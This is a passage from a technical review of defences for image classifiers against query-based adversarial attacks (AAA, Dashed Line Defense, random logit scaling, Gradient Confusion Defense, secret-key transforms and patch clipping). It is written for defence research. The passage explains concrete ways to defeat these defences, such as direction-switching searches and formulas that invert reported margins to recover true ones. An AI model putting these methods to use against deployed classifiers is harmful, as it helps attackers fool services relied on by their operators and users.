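Chen and colleagues tested the linear version on a WideResNet-28, using all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and perturbations of up to 8/255. The table gives the accuracy under Square Attack.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | After 100 queries | After 2,500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.78% | 39.38% | 0.09% |
| Adversarial training | 87.02% | 78.30% | 67.44% |
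| AAA (linear) | 94.84% | 81.36% | 80.59% |

With AAA, another 2,400 queries reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, which is consistent with most attacks getting trapped if they don't succeed early. Four other score-based attacks left the defended model with 76.71% to 85.95% accuracy after 2,500 queries. On ImageNet, at a perturbation budget of 4/255, Square Attack left a WideResNet-50 with 62.51% accuracy, compared with 9.25% without AAA.

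Chen and colleagues acknowledge that AAA does not improve worst-case robustness, so the comparison with adversarial training covers only attackers who follow the reported scores. AAA's protection also depends heavily on the attack. In one of their own tests, QueryNet, which trains three substitute networks on the service's answers and uses them to choose its queries, reduced the defended model's accuracy to 49.63%.

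### Searching upwards

In the two-coordinate example, the attacker defeated slope reversal by reversing the step. An attacker who sees only scores can do the same by looking for higher scores instead of lower ones. Against the linear version, an attacker could start at a true margin of 5.8 and keep only pictures with a higher reported margin. The true margin can then fall to 4.3, 3 and 1 as the reported margin rises from 0.2 to 5, and the next picture the attacker keeps may have a different label.

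Chen and colleagues tested their own defence against an attack that searched for higher reported margins. After 100 queries, it reduced the linear version's accuracy from 81.36% to 57.31%, and an attack that searched in both directions reduced it to 62.91%. Even 57.31% is well above the 39.38% that an ordinary attack leaves on the undefended model. One reason may be that an upward search works only within an interval. An attacker who starts at a true margin of 8 can lower it to just above 6, where the reported margin is almost 12. Lowering it further moves the picture into the next interval, where the reported margin falls to almost zero, so the attacker discards that change.

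The linear version has a more basic weakness, because applying its rule twice gives back the original margin, except exactly at the ends of intervals. For example, a true margin of 8 becomes 10, and 10 becomes 8. An attacker who knows τ can therefore recover the true margin from a single reported one and run the ordinary attack with no extra queries. The attacker can also work out τ from the reported margins, because they drop by about 2τ whenever the true margin crosses into a lower interval. The calibration step would make the recovered margins less exact, but the attacker only needs to know which of two pictures has the lower margin.

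Fu and colleagues say the sine version was a response to reviewers' comments on this weakness to reversed attacks. It is harder to undo because several true margins produce the same report. A report of 3, for instance, could mean a true margin of about 0.6, 3 or 5.4. An upward search also fails, because an attacker who starts from 4.3 can climb to a report of 5.8, at a true margin of about 1.7, but any further progress lowers the report again.

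In Chen and colleagues' tests, the sine version kept 78.34% accuracy against the ordinary attack, 76.41% against the upward search and 76.69% against the search in both directions. They concluded that defenders could also deal easily with adaptive attacks. This conclusion was premature because both adaptive attacks chose their direction from sudden drops in the linear version's outputs, which the sine version does not have. The tests also stopped after 100 queries, which leaves an attack little time to get out of a trap.

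### Switching direction

Fu and colleagues noticed that any stretch of the sine curve can mislead an attacker who is searching downwards or one who is searching upwards, but not both. Their attacker therefore alternates:

1. run Square Attack as usual, keeping pictures with a lower reported margin;
2. after 23 candidates in a row without an improvement, start keeping pictures with a higher reported margin instead;
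3. after another 23 failures, switch back;
4. continue until the label changes or the queries run out.

In the sine example, an attacker trying to lower the reported margin gets stuck at a true margin of 4.3 and switches to raising it. The reported margin then rises from 0.2 to 3.0 and 5.6 as the true margin falls to 3 and 2. Near 1.7 the attacker gets stuck again and switches back, and the reported margin falls from 5.8 towards zero with the true margin. Switching direction also gets an attacker across the gaps in the linear version. Just above a true margin of 6, an upward search stops, but a downward search accepts the drop into the next interval.

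Fu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that each network classified correctly, with a budget of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. The table gives the accuracy that remained after the attack.

| Network | Attack | No defence | AAA (linear) | AAA (sine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | Ordinary | 1.6% | 73.4% | 52.4% |
| WideResNet-50 | Switching | 5.9% | 22.2% | 36.8% |
| RegNet-Y | Ordinary | 3.1% | 79.9% | 61.7% |
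| RegNet-Y | Switching | 6.9% | 17.5% | 41.5% |
| MaxViT-T | Ordinary | 15.1% | 91.9% | 70.5% |
| MaxViT-T | Switching | 39.1% | 40.6% | 56.3% |

The linear version does better than the sine version against the ordinary attack but worse against the switching one. On MaxViT-T, the switching attack leaves almost the same accuracy with the linear version as with no defence. The results were similar with an ℓ2 budget of 10 and 1,500 queries. On WideResNet-50, switching attacks lowered accuracy from 87.4% to 26.9% with the linear version and from 70.7% to 50.6% with the sine version.

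The shape of the two curves probably explains why the sine version holds up better. The sine curve has a low point near 4.3, and the reported margin rises on both sides of it, so an attacker who switches to searching upward may move back towards a true margin of 7.7 instead of on towards 1.7. With the linear version, searching upward is correct everywhere inside an interval, and the attacker can go the wrong way only near the ends.

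The attack's success also depends on switching direction systematically. Fu and colleagues tried an attacker who never changed direction but accepted a worse picture at random half the time. On WideResNet-50, this left the linear version with 70.8% accuracy and the sine version with 55.8%, so the defence worked about as well as it did against the ordinary attack.

### The Pendulum attack

Dashtbani and colleagues described the same idea as the Pendulum attack and tested it against the sine version. Their attacker switches after k failures in a row. They used a ResNet-18, 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a budget of 0.05, up to 10,000 queries and an interval length of 4.

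| Attack | Success rate | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Square Attack | 45.80% | 115 |
| Pendulum, k = 5 | 74.88% | 2,370 |
| Pendulum, k = 10 | 81.42% | 2,946 |

More queries alone hardly helped the ordinary attacker. In a separate run, the success rate was 44.0% with a limit of 1,000 queries and 46.2% with a limit of 10,000. An attacker who switches direction can use the extra queries, so a test with 100 queries could not have shown how weak the sine version is.

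AAA still greatly increases the number of queries an attack needs. Without a defence, the ordinary attack fooled the same network on every picture, using 115 queries on average. Against AAA, the Pendulum attack needed over 20 times as many per success and still failed on almost a fifth of the pictures. Some of the difference is because the Pendulum average includes harder pictures, on which the ordinary attack never succeeded with the defence in place.

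AAA is therefore more useful when the query limit is lower. Javeri and colleagues ran the Pendulum attack on ViT-B/16, an ImageNet classifier, with a limit of 1,000 queries. Against AAA, it succeeded on 40.53% of images, while the ordinary attack succeeded on 26.74%. Without a defence, the ordinary attack succeeded on 97.90%.

Javeri and colleagues also looked at how often AAA reverses an attacker's direction. For ten CIFAR-10 pictures, they compared the direction suggested by the returned scores with the true one at each of 100 steps of Square Attack. The average angle between the two soon settled at about 8° to 10°, so the scores pointed nearly the right way most of the time. They take this as a sign that AAA fails to mislead attackers for long. But an attacker can be stuck even where the slope is correct. At a true margin of 4.4 in the earlier example, lowering the margin slightly still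 lowers the reported margin, but lowering it a little further raises the reported margin. A small angle at the attacker's current position therefore doesn't show that the attacker can make progress, and the drop from 97.90% to 26.74% suggests that it often can't.

### Does the attacker have to guess the defence first?

Chen and colleagues reply that an attacker must first work out which rule the service applies. They could add that reversing direction makes an attack on an undefended model less effective, since in their own test the upward search did not fool the undefended model on any picture.

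Reversing the slope works well against an attacker who only searches upwards, but much less well against one who switches direction. The switching attacker starts with an ordinary attack and changes direction only when progress stops, so they do not need to know the formula, the interval length or even that a defence exists. In Fu and colleagues' results for undefended networks, switching left WideResNet-50 and RegNet-Y with about four percentage points more accuracy than the ordinary attack did, which is a small disadvantage for an attacker who suspects a defence.

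On MaxViT-T the loss was 24 percentage points, probably because improvements are rarer on a network that is harder to attack, so an attacker who waits for only 23 failures often switches too early. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a comparison of attacks that work without access to the model, found that other recent architectures, such as ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, also tended to require more queries for a given success rate. But the ordinary attack against AAA usually succeeds early or not at all, so an attacker could begin with it and start switching after several hundred queries without success. This would keep most of the ordinary attack's speed against an undefended model.

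Attackers can also ignore the scores and use only the predicted labels. Chen and colleagues argue that label-only attacks are too slow to matter, and some of their results support this. With an ℓ2 budget of 1.5 and 2,500 queries, a label-only attack called RamBoAttack left the undefended WideResNet-28 with 94.10% accuracy, while Square Attack left it with 0.31%. With a budget of 2.5, however, RamBoAttack reduced accuracy to 10.38%. AAA hardly changes the labels, so RamBoAttack should do about as well against the defended model. Square Attack left the defended model with 63.46% accuracy at that budget, so an attacker allowed these larger changes could do far more damage with RamBoAttack, even without knowing anything about AAA.

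The remaining argument in the reply is that the defence makes attacks harder. The sine version kept 36.8% accuracy on WideResNet-50 against a switching attacker with 2,500 queries, compared with 1.6% for an undefended network under the ordinary attack. But 36.8% is only an upper bound, and Fu and colleagues' attack is simple and does not use the sine formula. An attacker who knew the formula could try to track the reported value through each turn of the curve and work out which possible margin was the true one.

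A developer can limit the damage from an attacker discovering the reversal by adding AAA to a network that is already harder to fool. Chen and colleagues combined the linear version with adversarial training, and the model kept 80.13% accuracy after 2,500 queries of Square Attack, almost the same as AAA alone. If an attacker undid the reversal, accuracy under the same attack should fall only to about 67.44%, the level of the adversarially trained network, instead of the ordinary network's 0.09%. However, the combination lowers clean accuracy from 94.84% to 87.02%, and preserving clean accuracy is one of the main advantages of changing only the scores.

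## Do discontinuous, random or secret changes to the signal hold up better?

An attacker who switches direction can beat AAA because the reported margin rises or falls long enough to give a usable trend. Later designs are meant to remove this trend by making the reported margin jump, scaling the scores at random, or computing misleading scores for each picture separately. Other researchers use a secret key to alter each picture before classifying it, instead of changing the scores.

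### Jumping between two branches

Fu and colleagues designed Dashed Line Defense (DLD) to mislead attackers in both directions at once. Like AAA, it divides the range of the true margin L into intervals of length τ and changes only the reported margin. Each interval has an upper branch, on which the reported margin rises with the true one, and a lower branch, on which it falls. If B = τ⌊L/τ⌋ is the start of the interval and r = L − B is the position within it, the service returns

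- B + hτ + (1 − h)r on the upper branch;
- B + hτ − hr on the lower branch.

The constant h, between 0 and 1, sets the height at which the branches meet. A set of narrow stripes decides which branch applies. In the main tests, τ = 6, h = 0.3 and the branch changes whenever the true margin moves by 0.12. An attacker who starts at a true margin of 5.8 and searches downwards might have this experience:

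| Query | True margin | Branch | Reported margin | Attacker's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.8 | Upper | 5.86 | – |
| 1 | 5.6 | Upper | 5.72 | Keep |
| 2 | 5.5 | Lower | 0.15 | Keep |
| 3 | 4.9 | Upper | 5.23 | Discard |
| 4 | 4.7 | Lower | 0.39 | Discard |
| 5 | 2.9 | Upper | 3.83 | Discard |
| 6 | 1 | Upper | 2.50 | Discard |

After query 2, every lower margin in the same interval produces a report above 0.15, so the attacker is stuck. Switching to an upward search helps only briefly. The attacker would then accept the picture at 4.9, but from there only a higher true margin gives a higher report within the interval. The defence also misleads honest users, since pictures with true margins of 5.6 and 5.5 get reports of 5.72 and 0.15.

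Fu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a random version of DLD, which picks the upper branch with probability p on each query. Let s be a limit on how far any single step of the attack can change the margin. If the starting margin is at least τ, an attacker who only searches downwards succeeds with probability at most

p^⌊(τ − s)/s⌋

however many queries they make. The attacker has to cross the last interval in short steps, and landing on the lower branch even once ends the attack. With τ = 6, p = ½ and s = 0.5, the bound is 1 in 2,048. With s = 2 it is 1 in 4, and with s above 3 it is 1, which guarantees nothing.

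The assumption of small steps is doubtful for Square Attack, which begins by changing the whole picture by the full budget. In the tests on WideResNet-50, it fooled the random version on 29.8% of the pictures, so some steps probably moved the margin by more than 2, or some pictures started with a margin below 6. The very small probabilities therefore don't describe these tests.

For an attacker who switches direction, the paper proves only a lower bound on the average number of switches, 2⌊(τ − 2s)/s⌋·p(1 − p). With the same values and s = 0.5, the bound is five switches. If each switch follows 23 failed candidates, the attacker wastes at least 115 of 2,500 queries on average. The actual number may be much higher, but the theorem does not prove that.

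Neither theorem covers the version that Fu and colleagues recommend, in which the same picture always gets the same report. They prefer it because an attacker can defeat the random version by repeating a query until both reports appear. The higher report always comes from the upper branch, which the attacker can then follow downwards. With p = ½, seeing both reports takes three queries on average (the paper gives five).

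The fixed version has a simpler weakness, which the paper does not test. The lower branch covers reports from B to B + hτ, and the upper branch covers those from there to B + τ. The branches don't overlap, so each report reveals its own interval and branch. An attacker who knows τ and h can subtract B from the report to get a remainder q, and then compute

- r = (q − hτ)/(1 − h) if q is greater than hτ;
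- r = (hτ − q)/h otherwise.

In the example, a report of 0.15 gives (1.8 − 0.15)/0.3 = 5.5, and a report of 3.83 gives (3.83 − 1.8)/0.7 = 2.9. The attacker recovers the true margin from a single query without knowing where the stripes are. An attacker who doesn't know τ and h could try different values and look for a pair that makes the recovered margin change gradually when the picture does.

### Why 60.9% is weak evidence

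Fu and colleagues tested DLD against four versions of Square Attack, using a budget of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. The accuracy of WideResNet-50 was as follows.

| Attack | No defence | DLD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.6% | 72.3% |
| Switching direction | 5.9% | 71.9% |
| Accepting worse pictures half the time | 36.4% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 60.9% |

They report the lowest figure in the last column, 60.9%, as DLD's worst case. It comes from simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse picture to escape a local minimum. If a new picture raises the reported margin by Δ, the attacker accepts it with probability exp(−Δ/T). The temperature T starts at 25 and falls by 0.3% with each step.

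This attack is very weak. At the starting temperature of 25, it accepts a picture that is worse by 5 about 82% of the time, so its first steps are almost random. By the time it becomes selective, Square Attack is using smaller squares and makes less progress per step. After 20 rejections in a row, the temperature returns to 25 and the steps become almost random again.

Without any defence, annealing leaves 58.1% of the pictures correctly classified, although the ordinary attack finds adversarial examples within the budget for nearly all of them. Used alone, annealing would therefore make an unprotected network look 58.1% robust. The 60.9% for DLD is only 2.8 percentage points higher, so almost all of it could be due to the weakness of the attack. With an ℓ2 budget on MaxViT-T, annealing left 81.6% accuracy without a defence and 81.5% with DLD.

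Annealing also fails to reveal how weak the linear version of AAA is. This defence keeps 61.9% accuracy under annealing, slightly more than DLD, but only 22.2% under the switching attack.

Fu and colleagues call the 60.9% a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its strategy. That would be true only if no better attack existed, but they tried only four attacks. An attacker who recovered the true margin exactly could run the ordinary attack as if there were no defence, which would reduce the figure to 1.6%. The tests do support the narrower claim that DLD resists the switching attack far better than AAA does.

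### Random scaling and random noise

Random Logit Scaling (RLS), by Dashtbani and colleagues, multiplies all the logits by a positive number m. The service draws a new m for every query, for example uniformly between 0.5 and 10. The classes stay in the same order, so the label never changes, but a margin of L becomes mL. For the cat picture with a margin of 5, the service can report any margin from 2.5 to 50.

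If an attacker lowers that margin from 5 to 4, the second report is lower than the first only 61% of the time. A low draw of m hinders the attack for longer, because the attacker compares each new picture with the lowest report so far. If m was 0.5 when the margin was 5, the report was 2.5. A much better picture, with a margin of 1, would get a lower report only if m came out below 2.5, which happens on 21% of queries.

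With a limit of 10,000 queries, RLS lowered Square Attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from 100% to 59.85%. Drawing m from a wider range, up to 1,000, lowered it to 43.05%. Dashtbani and colleagues offer no certified guarantee and acknowledge that enough repeated queries could remove the effect of the randomness. When the attacker averaged 100 outputs for each candidate image, the success rate was about 74% with the narrower range and 73% with the wider one.

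They nevertheless argue that RLS provides genuine robustness, because raising the query limit from 5,000 to 10,000 adds only about two percentage points to the attacker's success rate. But success also levels off when an attacker is stuck. In the same test, success against the sine version of AAA levels off just as much, yet their own Pendulum attack succeeds against it on most pictures.

RLS also leaves some score information intact, because multiplying every logit by the same number does not change the ratio of two differences between logits. The DLR loss is such a ratio, so for the cat picture it stays at −5/8 whatever m is. An attacker who replaces the margin with this loss should see no randomness and need only one query per candidate. Dashtbani and colleagues did not test this, although they assume an attacker who knows the defence and receives the scaled logits.

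If the service returns probabilities instead, the attacker can use the differences between their logarithms, unless the probabilities have been rounded to 0 or 1. The wider range usually causes this rounding. At a margin of 5, any m above about 21 makes the runner-up's probability too small for a 32-bit number, and 98% of draws are above 21. The service then returns little more than a label, so honest users lose their confidence scores too. The narrower range keeps more of that information, but it still raises the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 2.68% to 4.01%.

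Boundary defence, which Aithal and Li proposed in 2022, adds random noise to each score the service returns, but only when the model is uncertain, meaning its top score is not above a threshold. Attackers have to pass through the uncertain region near the decision boundary, while most honest queries stay outside it.

Unlike DLD and RLS, this rule can change the label. If two logits differ by 0.5 and each receives noise with a standard deviation of 1, their order reverses 36% of the time. These label changes also disrupt label-only attacks near the boundary, but the attacker can repeat a query and take the most common answer.

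In tests by Dashtbani and colleagues, boundary defence lowered clean accuracy by 0.44 percentage points on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and 2.2 on an ImageNet ResNet-50. Square Attack succeeded on 66.19% of the CIFAR-10 pictures and 87.78% of the ImageNet pictures. Averaging 50 answers raised its success rate on CIFAR-10 to 88.94%. Dashtbani and colleagues describe the defence only as noise on the logits and do not mention a threshold, so the original rule might reduce accuracy less than these figures suggest.

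### Misleading scores for each picture

Javeri and colleagues avoid randomness because attackers can average it out. Their Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD) uses the network's Jacobian, a table of how fast each logit changes with each pixel value. Let f be the true gap between the two highest probabilities, which the attacker wants to reduce. For each query, the service

1. computes the true probabilities and the Jacobian J;
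2. computes a target slope, −JᵀJ∇f, where ∇f lists how fast f changes with each logit;
3. searches for a set of probabilities whose own slope is as close as possible to the target's direction, with a total change of at most 0.5;
4. rescales these probabilities to add up to 1 and, if a different class now comes first, swaps the two so that the label stays the same.

On ImageNet, the service adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities before rescaling. The whole procedure adds about 15% to the time per prediction. The total change to the scores averaged 0.58 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, compared with 0.28 for AAA. The 0.58 average exceeds the limit of 0.5, probably because the adjustments in step 4 come after the search.

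GCD aims to return a slope that opposes the true one, but the softmax makes this hard. Raising the top class's logit always widens the gap between the two highest probabilities, and raising any other logit narrows it or leaves it unchanged. This holds for every set of probabilities with the same class on top, so the true and returned slopes never have opposite signs for any logit. When the attacker works with pixels, the Jacobian can still make the two directions differ. The average angle between them ranged from 24.5° to 84.4° for ten ImageNet pictures, with many near 50°, and was about 25° to 28° on CIFAR-10. These averages are all below 90°, so GCD shifts the attacker's direction without reversing it. At 50°, an attacker who tries a very small random change would misjudge its effect about 28% of the time.

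The calculation also assumes that, because the returned scores are close to the true scores, they change in the same way when the pixels change. But functions with similar values can have very different slopes, as with the tiny sine wave in *Gradient Concealment*. An attacker who measures the slope by sending slightly different pictures may therefore not find the one the service planned.

Javeri and colleagues support GCD with two theorems. One puts an upper bound on how much slope can remain after a given number of attack steps, and opposing gradients raise that bound. A higher upper bound weakens the attacker's guarantee of success, but proving that the attack becomes slower would require a lower bound. Fu and colleagues make the same objection to the analysis of an earlier defence based on input noise.

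The other theorem gives a lower bound on the chance that an attacker misjudges a step. This bound equals the angle divided by 180°, minus a correction that grows with the step size and the number of pixel values. The correction is negligible only for very small steps, so the theorem gives little information about the large squares that Square Attack uses.

With a limit of 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, Square Attack succeeded on 30.71% of images against GCD, compared with 43.41% against the sine version of AAA and 47.31% against RLS. The adaptive tests used ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, with the following success rates:

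| Attack | AAA (sine) | GCD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Square Attack (ℓ∞) | 26.74% | 33.83% |
| Averaging ten answers (EOT) | 21.94% | 24.04% |
| Pendulum | 40.53% | 30.12% |

Javeri and colleagues take the more successful of the two adaptive attacks as the worst case, which gives 30.12% for GCD, 36.19% for RLS and 40.53% for AAA. But the ordinary attack, which uses no knowledge of the defence, succeeds against GCD more often than either adaptive one. (They do not state the norm for the adaptive tests, but the AAA figures fit only ℓ∞. Averaging cannot help against AAA, yet 21.94% is twice the ordinary ℓ2 attack's 10.9%.)

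GCD always returns the same scores for the same picture, so averaging ten answers uses ten queries and gives the attacker no new information. The Pendulum attack changes direction to follow the waves in AAA's curve, which GCD doesn't have. Both attacks are adapted to other defences, so their failure against GCD is as uninformative as annealing's failure against DLD. The worst case on this network is at least 33.83%.

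In a test designed for GCD, the attacker might estimate each direction from many more queries, since even a direction 50° off still leads towards a lower margin. The attacker could also train a substitute network, apply GCD to it, and learn to predict the true scores from the returned ones. Javeri and colleagues report no such test.

### The cost of using only labels

DLD, RLS and GCD all keep the predicted label, so a label-only attacker gets the same answers as without a defence. Fu and colleagues place label-only attacks outside DLD's scope. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for RLS, but justify their focus on score-based attacks by the number of queries needed. Like Chen and colleagues, they estimate that strong score-based attacks need only dozens of queries for each adversarial example, while label-only attacks need thousands.

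The difference arises because a label shows only whether the picture is still misclassified. An attacker can still find one point on the decision boundary quickly, by drawing a line from a misclassified picture to the original and repeatedly testing the midpoint of the part that contains the boundary. Ten queries locate the crossing to within a thousandth of the line's length. Finding out how the boundary slopes across thousands of pixel values takes many more queries, because each one gives only a yes or a no.

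A defence that preserves labels can't force an attacker to use more queries than a label-only attack needs, because the attacker can switch to that attack once the score-based one becomes slower. The Pendulum attack on AAA already needs thousands of queries per success, so a label-only attack may work just as well.

Increasing the number of queries an attack needs from dozens to thousands can still help a service that limits or monitors its users. Dashtbani and colleagues point out that the extra queries make an attack easier to detect. The protection is weaker when an attacker can use the same queries to attack many images. Papernot and colleagues, for instance, built a substitute model with only 800 labelled queries and could then use it to attack any number of digit images, although with a large perturbation budget.

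### Secret sign flips

*Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification* (Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues, 2019) flips signs in the picture's discrete cosine transform (DCT) instead of changing the scores. The DCT describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad shading to fine detail. Each pattern has a coefficient that gives its strength, and flipping the coefficient's sign swaps the pattern's light and dark parts.

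The defender

1. applies the DCT and divides the coefficients into four equal blocks, one for broad patterns and three for finer vertical, horizontal and diagonal detail;
2. flips the signs of some coefficients in one of the three finer blocks, as a secret key dictates;
3. converts the result back into a picture and trains a classifier on pictures altered with that key;
4. repeats this with other blocks and keys, for a total of 3 to 15 classifiers;
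5. adds up the classifiers' outputs and predicts the class with the highest total.

For a CIFAR-10 picture, each block has 16 by 16 coefficients, so there are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys. No information is lost, because anyone with the key can flip the signs back. Both the DCT and the flips are linear, so an attacker with the keys and the classifiers' parameters could compute exact gradients.

Taran and colleagues therefore assume a "grey-box" attacker, who knows the design and has the training data but not the keys or the system's internal values. They acknowledge that an attacker who can access those values might discover the keys, use BPDA, or replace the secret step with a bypass. They used Carlini and Wagner's attacks, with limits on the ℓ2 norm, the ℓ∞ norm or the number of changed pixels (ℓ0). The table gives error rates on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures.

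| Attack | Ordinary classifier | Sign flips, 3 classifiers | Sign flips, 15 classifiers | Zeroing, 3 classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 21.2% | 19.2% | 21.1% |
| ℓ2 | 100% | 22.42% | 20.92% | 23.28% |
| ℓ∞ | 100% | 22.8% | 20.92% | 23.27% |
| ℓ0 | 100% | 25.72% | 23.28% | 27.08% |

The secret key can explain very little of the protection suggested by the fall from 100% to about 21%. In the test shown in the last column, each classifier set all the coefficients in its block to zero. The blocks had fixed sizes and positions, so nothing about the rule was secret, but the error rates were still within about 1.4 percentage points of those for three classifiers with secret flips.

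*Machine learning through cryptographic glasses* (2020), a follow-up with more experiments, suggests a better explanation. The attacker trained an ordinary classifier, made adversarial examples for it, and transferred them to the defended system. The examples did poorly there, but they also did poorly against a second undefended classifier with the same design and different starting weights. The attack stopped as soon as a picture crossed the first classifier's boundary, so a slightly different boundary was enough to make the examples fail.

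The follow-up also tested a direct attack that changes one, three or five pixels and needs no gradients. The attack raised the error of undefended networks to between 35% and 80%, while the defended system's error stayed close to its level on clean pictures. But this version of the system also had a filter that replaces any pixel that differs too much from its neighbours, and such a filter could stop this attack without any key.

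### Attacks that do not need the key

*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018), an earlier paper from the same group, bases this approach on Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure when the attacker knows everything about it except the key. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) adds that the defender may keep a small secret even in a white-box test, if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker cannot extract it.

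A secret method doesn't meet this standard, because once one attacker discovers AAA's reversal, every service that uses AAA loses the benefit. If a key leaks, a service can choose another and keep its method, although with these defences it must also retrain the classifiers. The constants τ and h in DLD could in principle serve as a key, but they are only two numbers, and an attacker can check guesses against the reported margins.

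A large number of possible keys protects only against guessing. *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020) shuffles the pixels within each block of a picture, and a block of 16 pixels has about 21 trillion possible orders. The paper's adaptive attack picked a key at random, ran PGD with it and reversed the shuffle, so it almost always used the wrong key.

Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, found a way to attack without guessing. Their attacker has the trained classifier and the training data, but not the key, and

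1. keeps the classifier's parameters fixed;
2. puts a new, trainable network in place of the secret transformation;
3. trains only this network until the combination classifies ordinary pictures correctly;
4. runs PGD on the combination and sends the altered pictures to the real system.

The classifier was trained on transformed pictures, so its parameters contain enough information to train a replacement for the transformation. The replacement and the classifier together were almost as accurate on test pictures as the real system. Rusu and colleagues report that the attack defeated a key-based defence that others had assumed was robust, and they give pixel shuffling within blocks as an example of this kind of defence. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023), which proposes another key-based defence, also acknowledges that carefully designed adaptive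 attacks can bypass the earlier one.

This does not directly refute Taran and colleagues, because their attacker has no access to the trained parameters. But that assumption makes the parameters secret as well as the key. Keeping an ordinary classifier's parameters private also denies the attacker exact gradients, so a test of the key has to show what protection it adds beyond private parameters. Neither secret stops an attacker who needs only the model's output scores or labels.

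Rusu and colleagues also built their own key-based defence. It fits a small network to each picture, starting from random values set by a 64-bit key, and classifies the activations inside that network. Their bypass attack found more adversarial examples than the other attacks they tried, but the defence still hindered it. They do not claim that the classifier is robust.

The comparison with cryptography is limited because encrypted text should look random to anyone without the key, while a classifier has to give useful answers to everyone, including attackers. Rusu and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Garg and colleagues that a classifier could still be secure in a similar sense if adversarial examples existed but finding them took an impractical amount of computation. They describe building such a classifier for images as an open problem.

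## When does clipping make a model more robust?

Clipping can make a model more robust by limiting how much each part of the input affects the answer. Suppose a model divides a picture into ten patches and adds up their contributions to the margin. In a clean picture each patch contributes 1, so the margin is 10. An attacker who controls one patch fills it with a pattern that changes its contribution to −50. The margin becomes 9 − 50 = −41, and the model gives the wrong answer. If the model clips each contribution to between −1 and 1 before adding them, the same attack leaves a margin of 9 − 1 = 8. No other pattern in that patch can lower the margin further, even if the attacker knows the clipping rule and every parameter.

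### A bound that covers every attack

More generally, suppose a model clips each vote to between −c and c and adds the votes up, and an attacker can change at most k of them. Each vote can fall by at most 2c, so

margin under attack ≥ clean margin − 2ck

A tighter bound is the sum of the votes the attacker cannot reach, minus ck. If this is positive for every set of votes the attacker could choose and against every rival class, no attack of this kind can change the label, and the picture has a certificate. In the example, the certificate holds against an attacker with four patches (6 − 4 = 2) but not against one with five (5 − 5 = 0).

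Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model classifies correctly and with a certificate. Unlike robust accuracy, it cannot overstate worst-case accuracy.

The certificate distinguishes this case from gradient masking. Clipping does flatten the gradient here, but the certificate depends on the clean votes, the limit c and the number of votes k that the attacker can reach, not on any attack failing.

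In most attacks on image classifiers, k is too large for the bound to guarantee anything. An attacker who may change every pixel by up to 8/255 can reach all ten votes, and the bound becomes 10 − 20 = −10. The bounded ReLU had the same problem. It limited each activation, but the attacker could influence all of them at once.

### Defences against adversarial patches

Some attackers can change only a small area of a picture, but can change it as much as they like, for instance by putting a printed sticker on a road sign. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) examined why these adversarial patches work so well. A patch covering 3% of the pixels made ResNet-50 misclassify 99.9% of ImageNet pictures.

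Xiang and colleagues found two causes. The first is that a small patch can affect most of the local features that ResNet-50 computes and averages. Each feature depends on an area of up to 483 by 483 pixels, called its receptive field, which is larger than a standard ImageNet input of 224 by 224. When they classified each feature separately, the patch raised the share classified wrongly from 59.9% to 84.4%. The second cause is that the patch produced extremely large scores for the wrong class, which dominated the average, like the vote of −50.

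A certificate therefore needs small receptive fields as well as clipping. Brendel and Bethge's BagNet has versions whose features each depend on a square only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. If the squares are 17 pixels wide and start every 8 pixels, a standard input contains 26 by 26, or 676, of them. A patch 32 pixels wide overlaps at most six squares in each direction, so the attacker controls at most 36 of the 676 votes.

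Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2020) combined this kind of network with clipped votes in *Clipped BagNet*. *DetectorGuard* (2021) uses the same combination to protect object detectors from patches that hide objects. It computes the lowest score a class can receive by setting every local score the patch could reach to zero and adding up the rest. If the clipping range is 0 to c and the patch can reach k local scores, a rival class can receive at most kc plus the sum of its other scores. A developer compares these two bounds for every possible position of the patch.

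Xiang and colleagues replaced clipping with a rule that removes abnormally large local scores. The rule removes the patch's scores if an attacker makes them large, and they have little effect if the attacker keeps them small. Xiang and colleagues proved that the model recovers the right label on certified pictures, and reported better certified and clean accuracy than Clipped BagNet. One likely reason is that a false vote still counts for c after clipping but for nothing after removal. However, *DetectorGuard* notes that the removal rule has only limited robustness against several patches at once. With clipping, a second patch of the same size at most doubles k.

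By 2021, networks with small receptive fields had reached 60% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 against patches of 5 by 5 pixels, with 86% clean accuracy. On ImageNet, early methods reached only about 20% to 36% certified accuracy.

Small receptive fields reduce clean accuracy because the network cannot relate distant parts of a picture. According to Xiang and colleagues, the 17-pixel BagNet includes the right class in its top five predictions about as often as AlexNet, a network from 2012. Clipping can reduce clean accuracy further by limiting strong evidence for the right class. If one patch contributes 5 and the other nine contribute −0.3 each, the margin is 2.3. Clipping each contribution to between −1 and 1 reduces the margin to −1.7, and the model misclassifies a clean picture.

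In *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021) clip the length (norm) of whole feature vectors instead of individual votes. They found that universal patches, which work on many different pictures, usually produce deep feature vectors with very large norms, so they added a differentiable layer that reduces these norms and works in various existing networks. But in a network such as ResNet-50, the patch still affects most features, so clipping their norms does not give a useful certificate by itself. The case for this defence therefore depends on how strong the attacks used to test it were.

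### Activation rules combined with adversarial training

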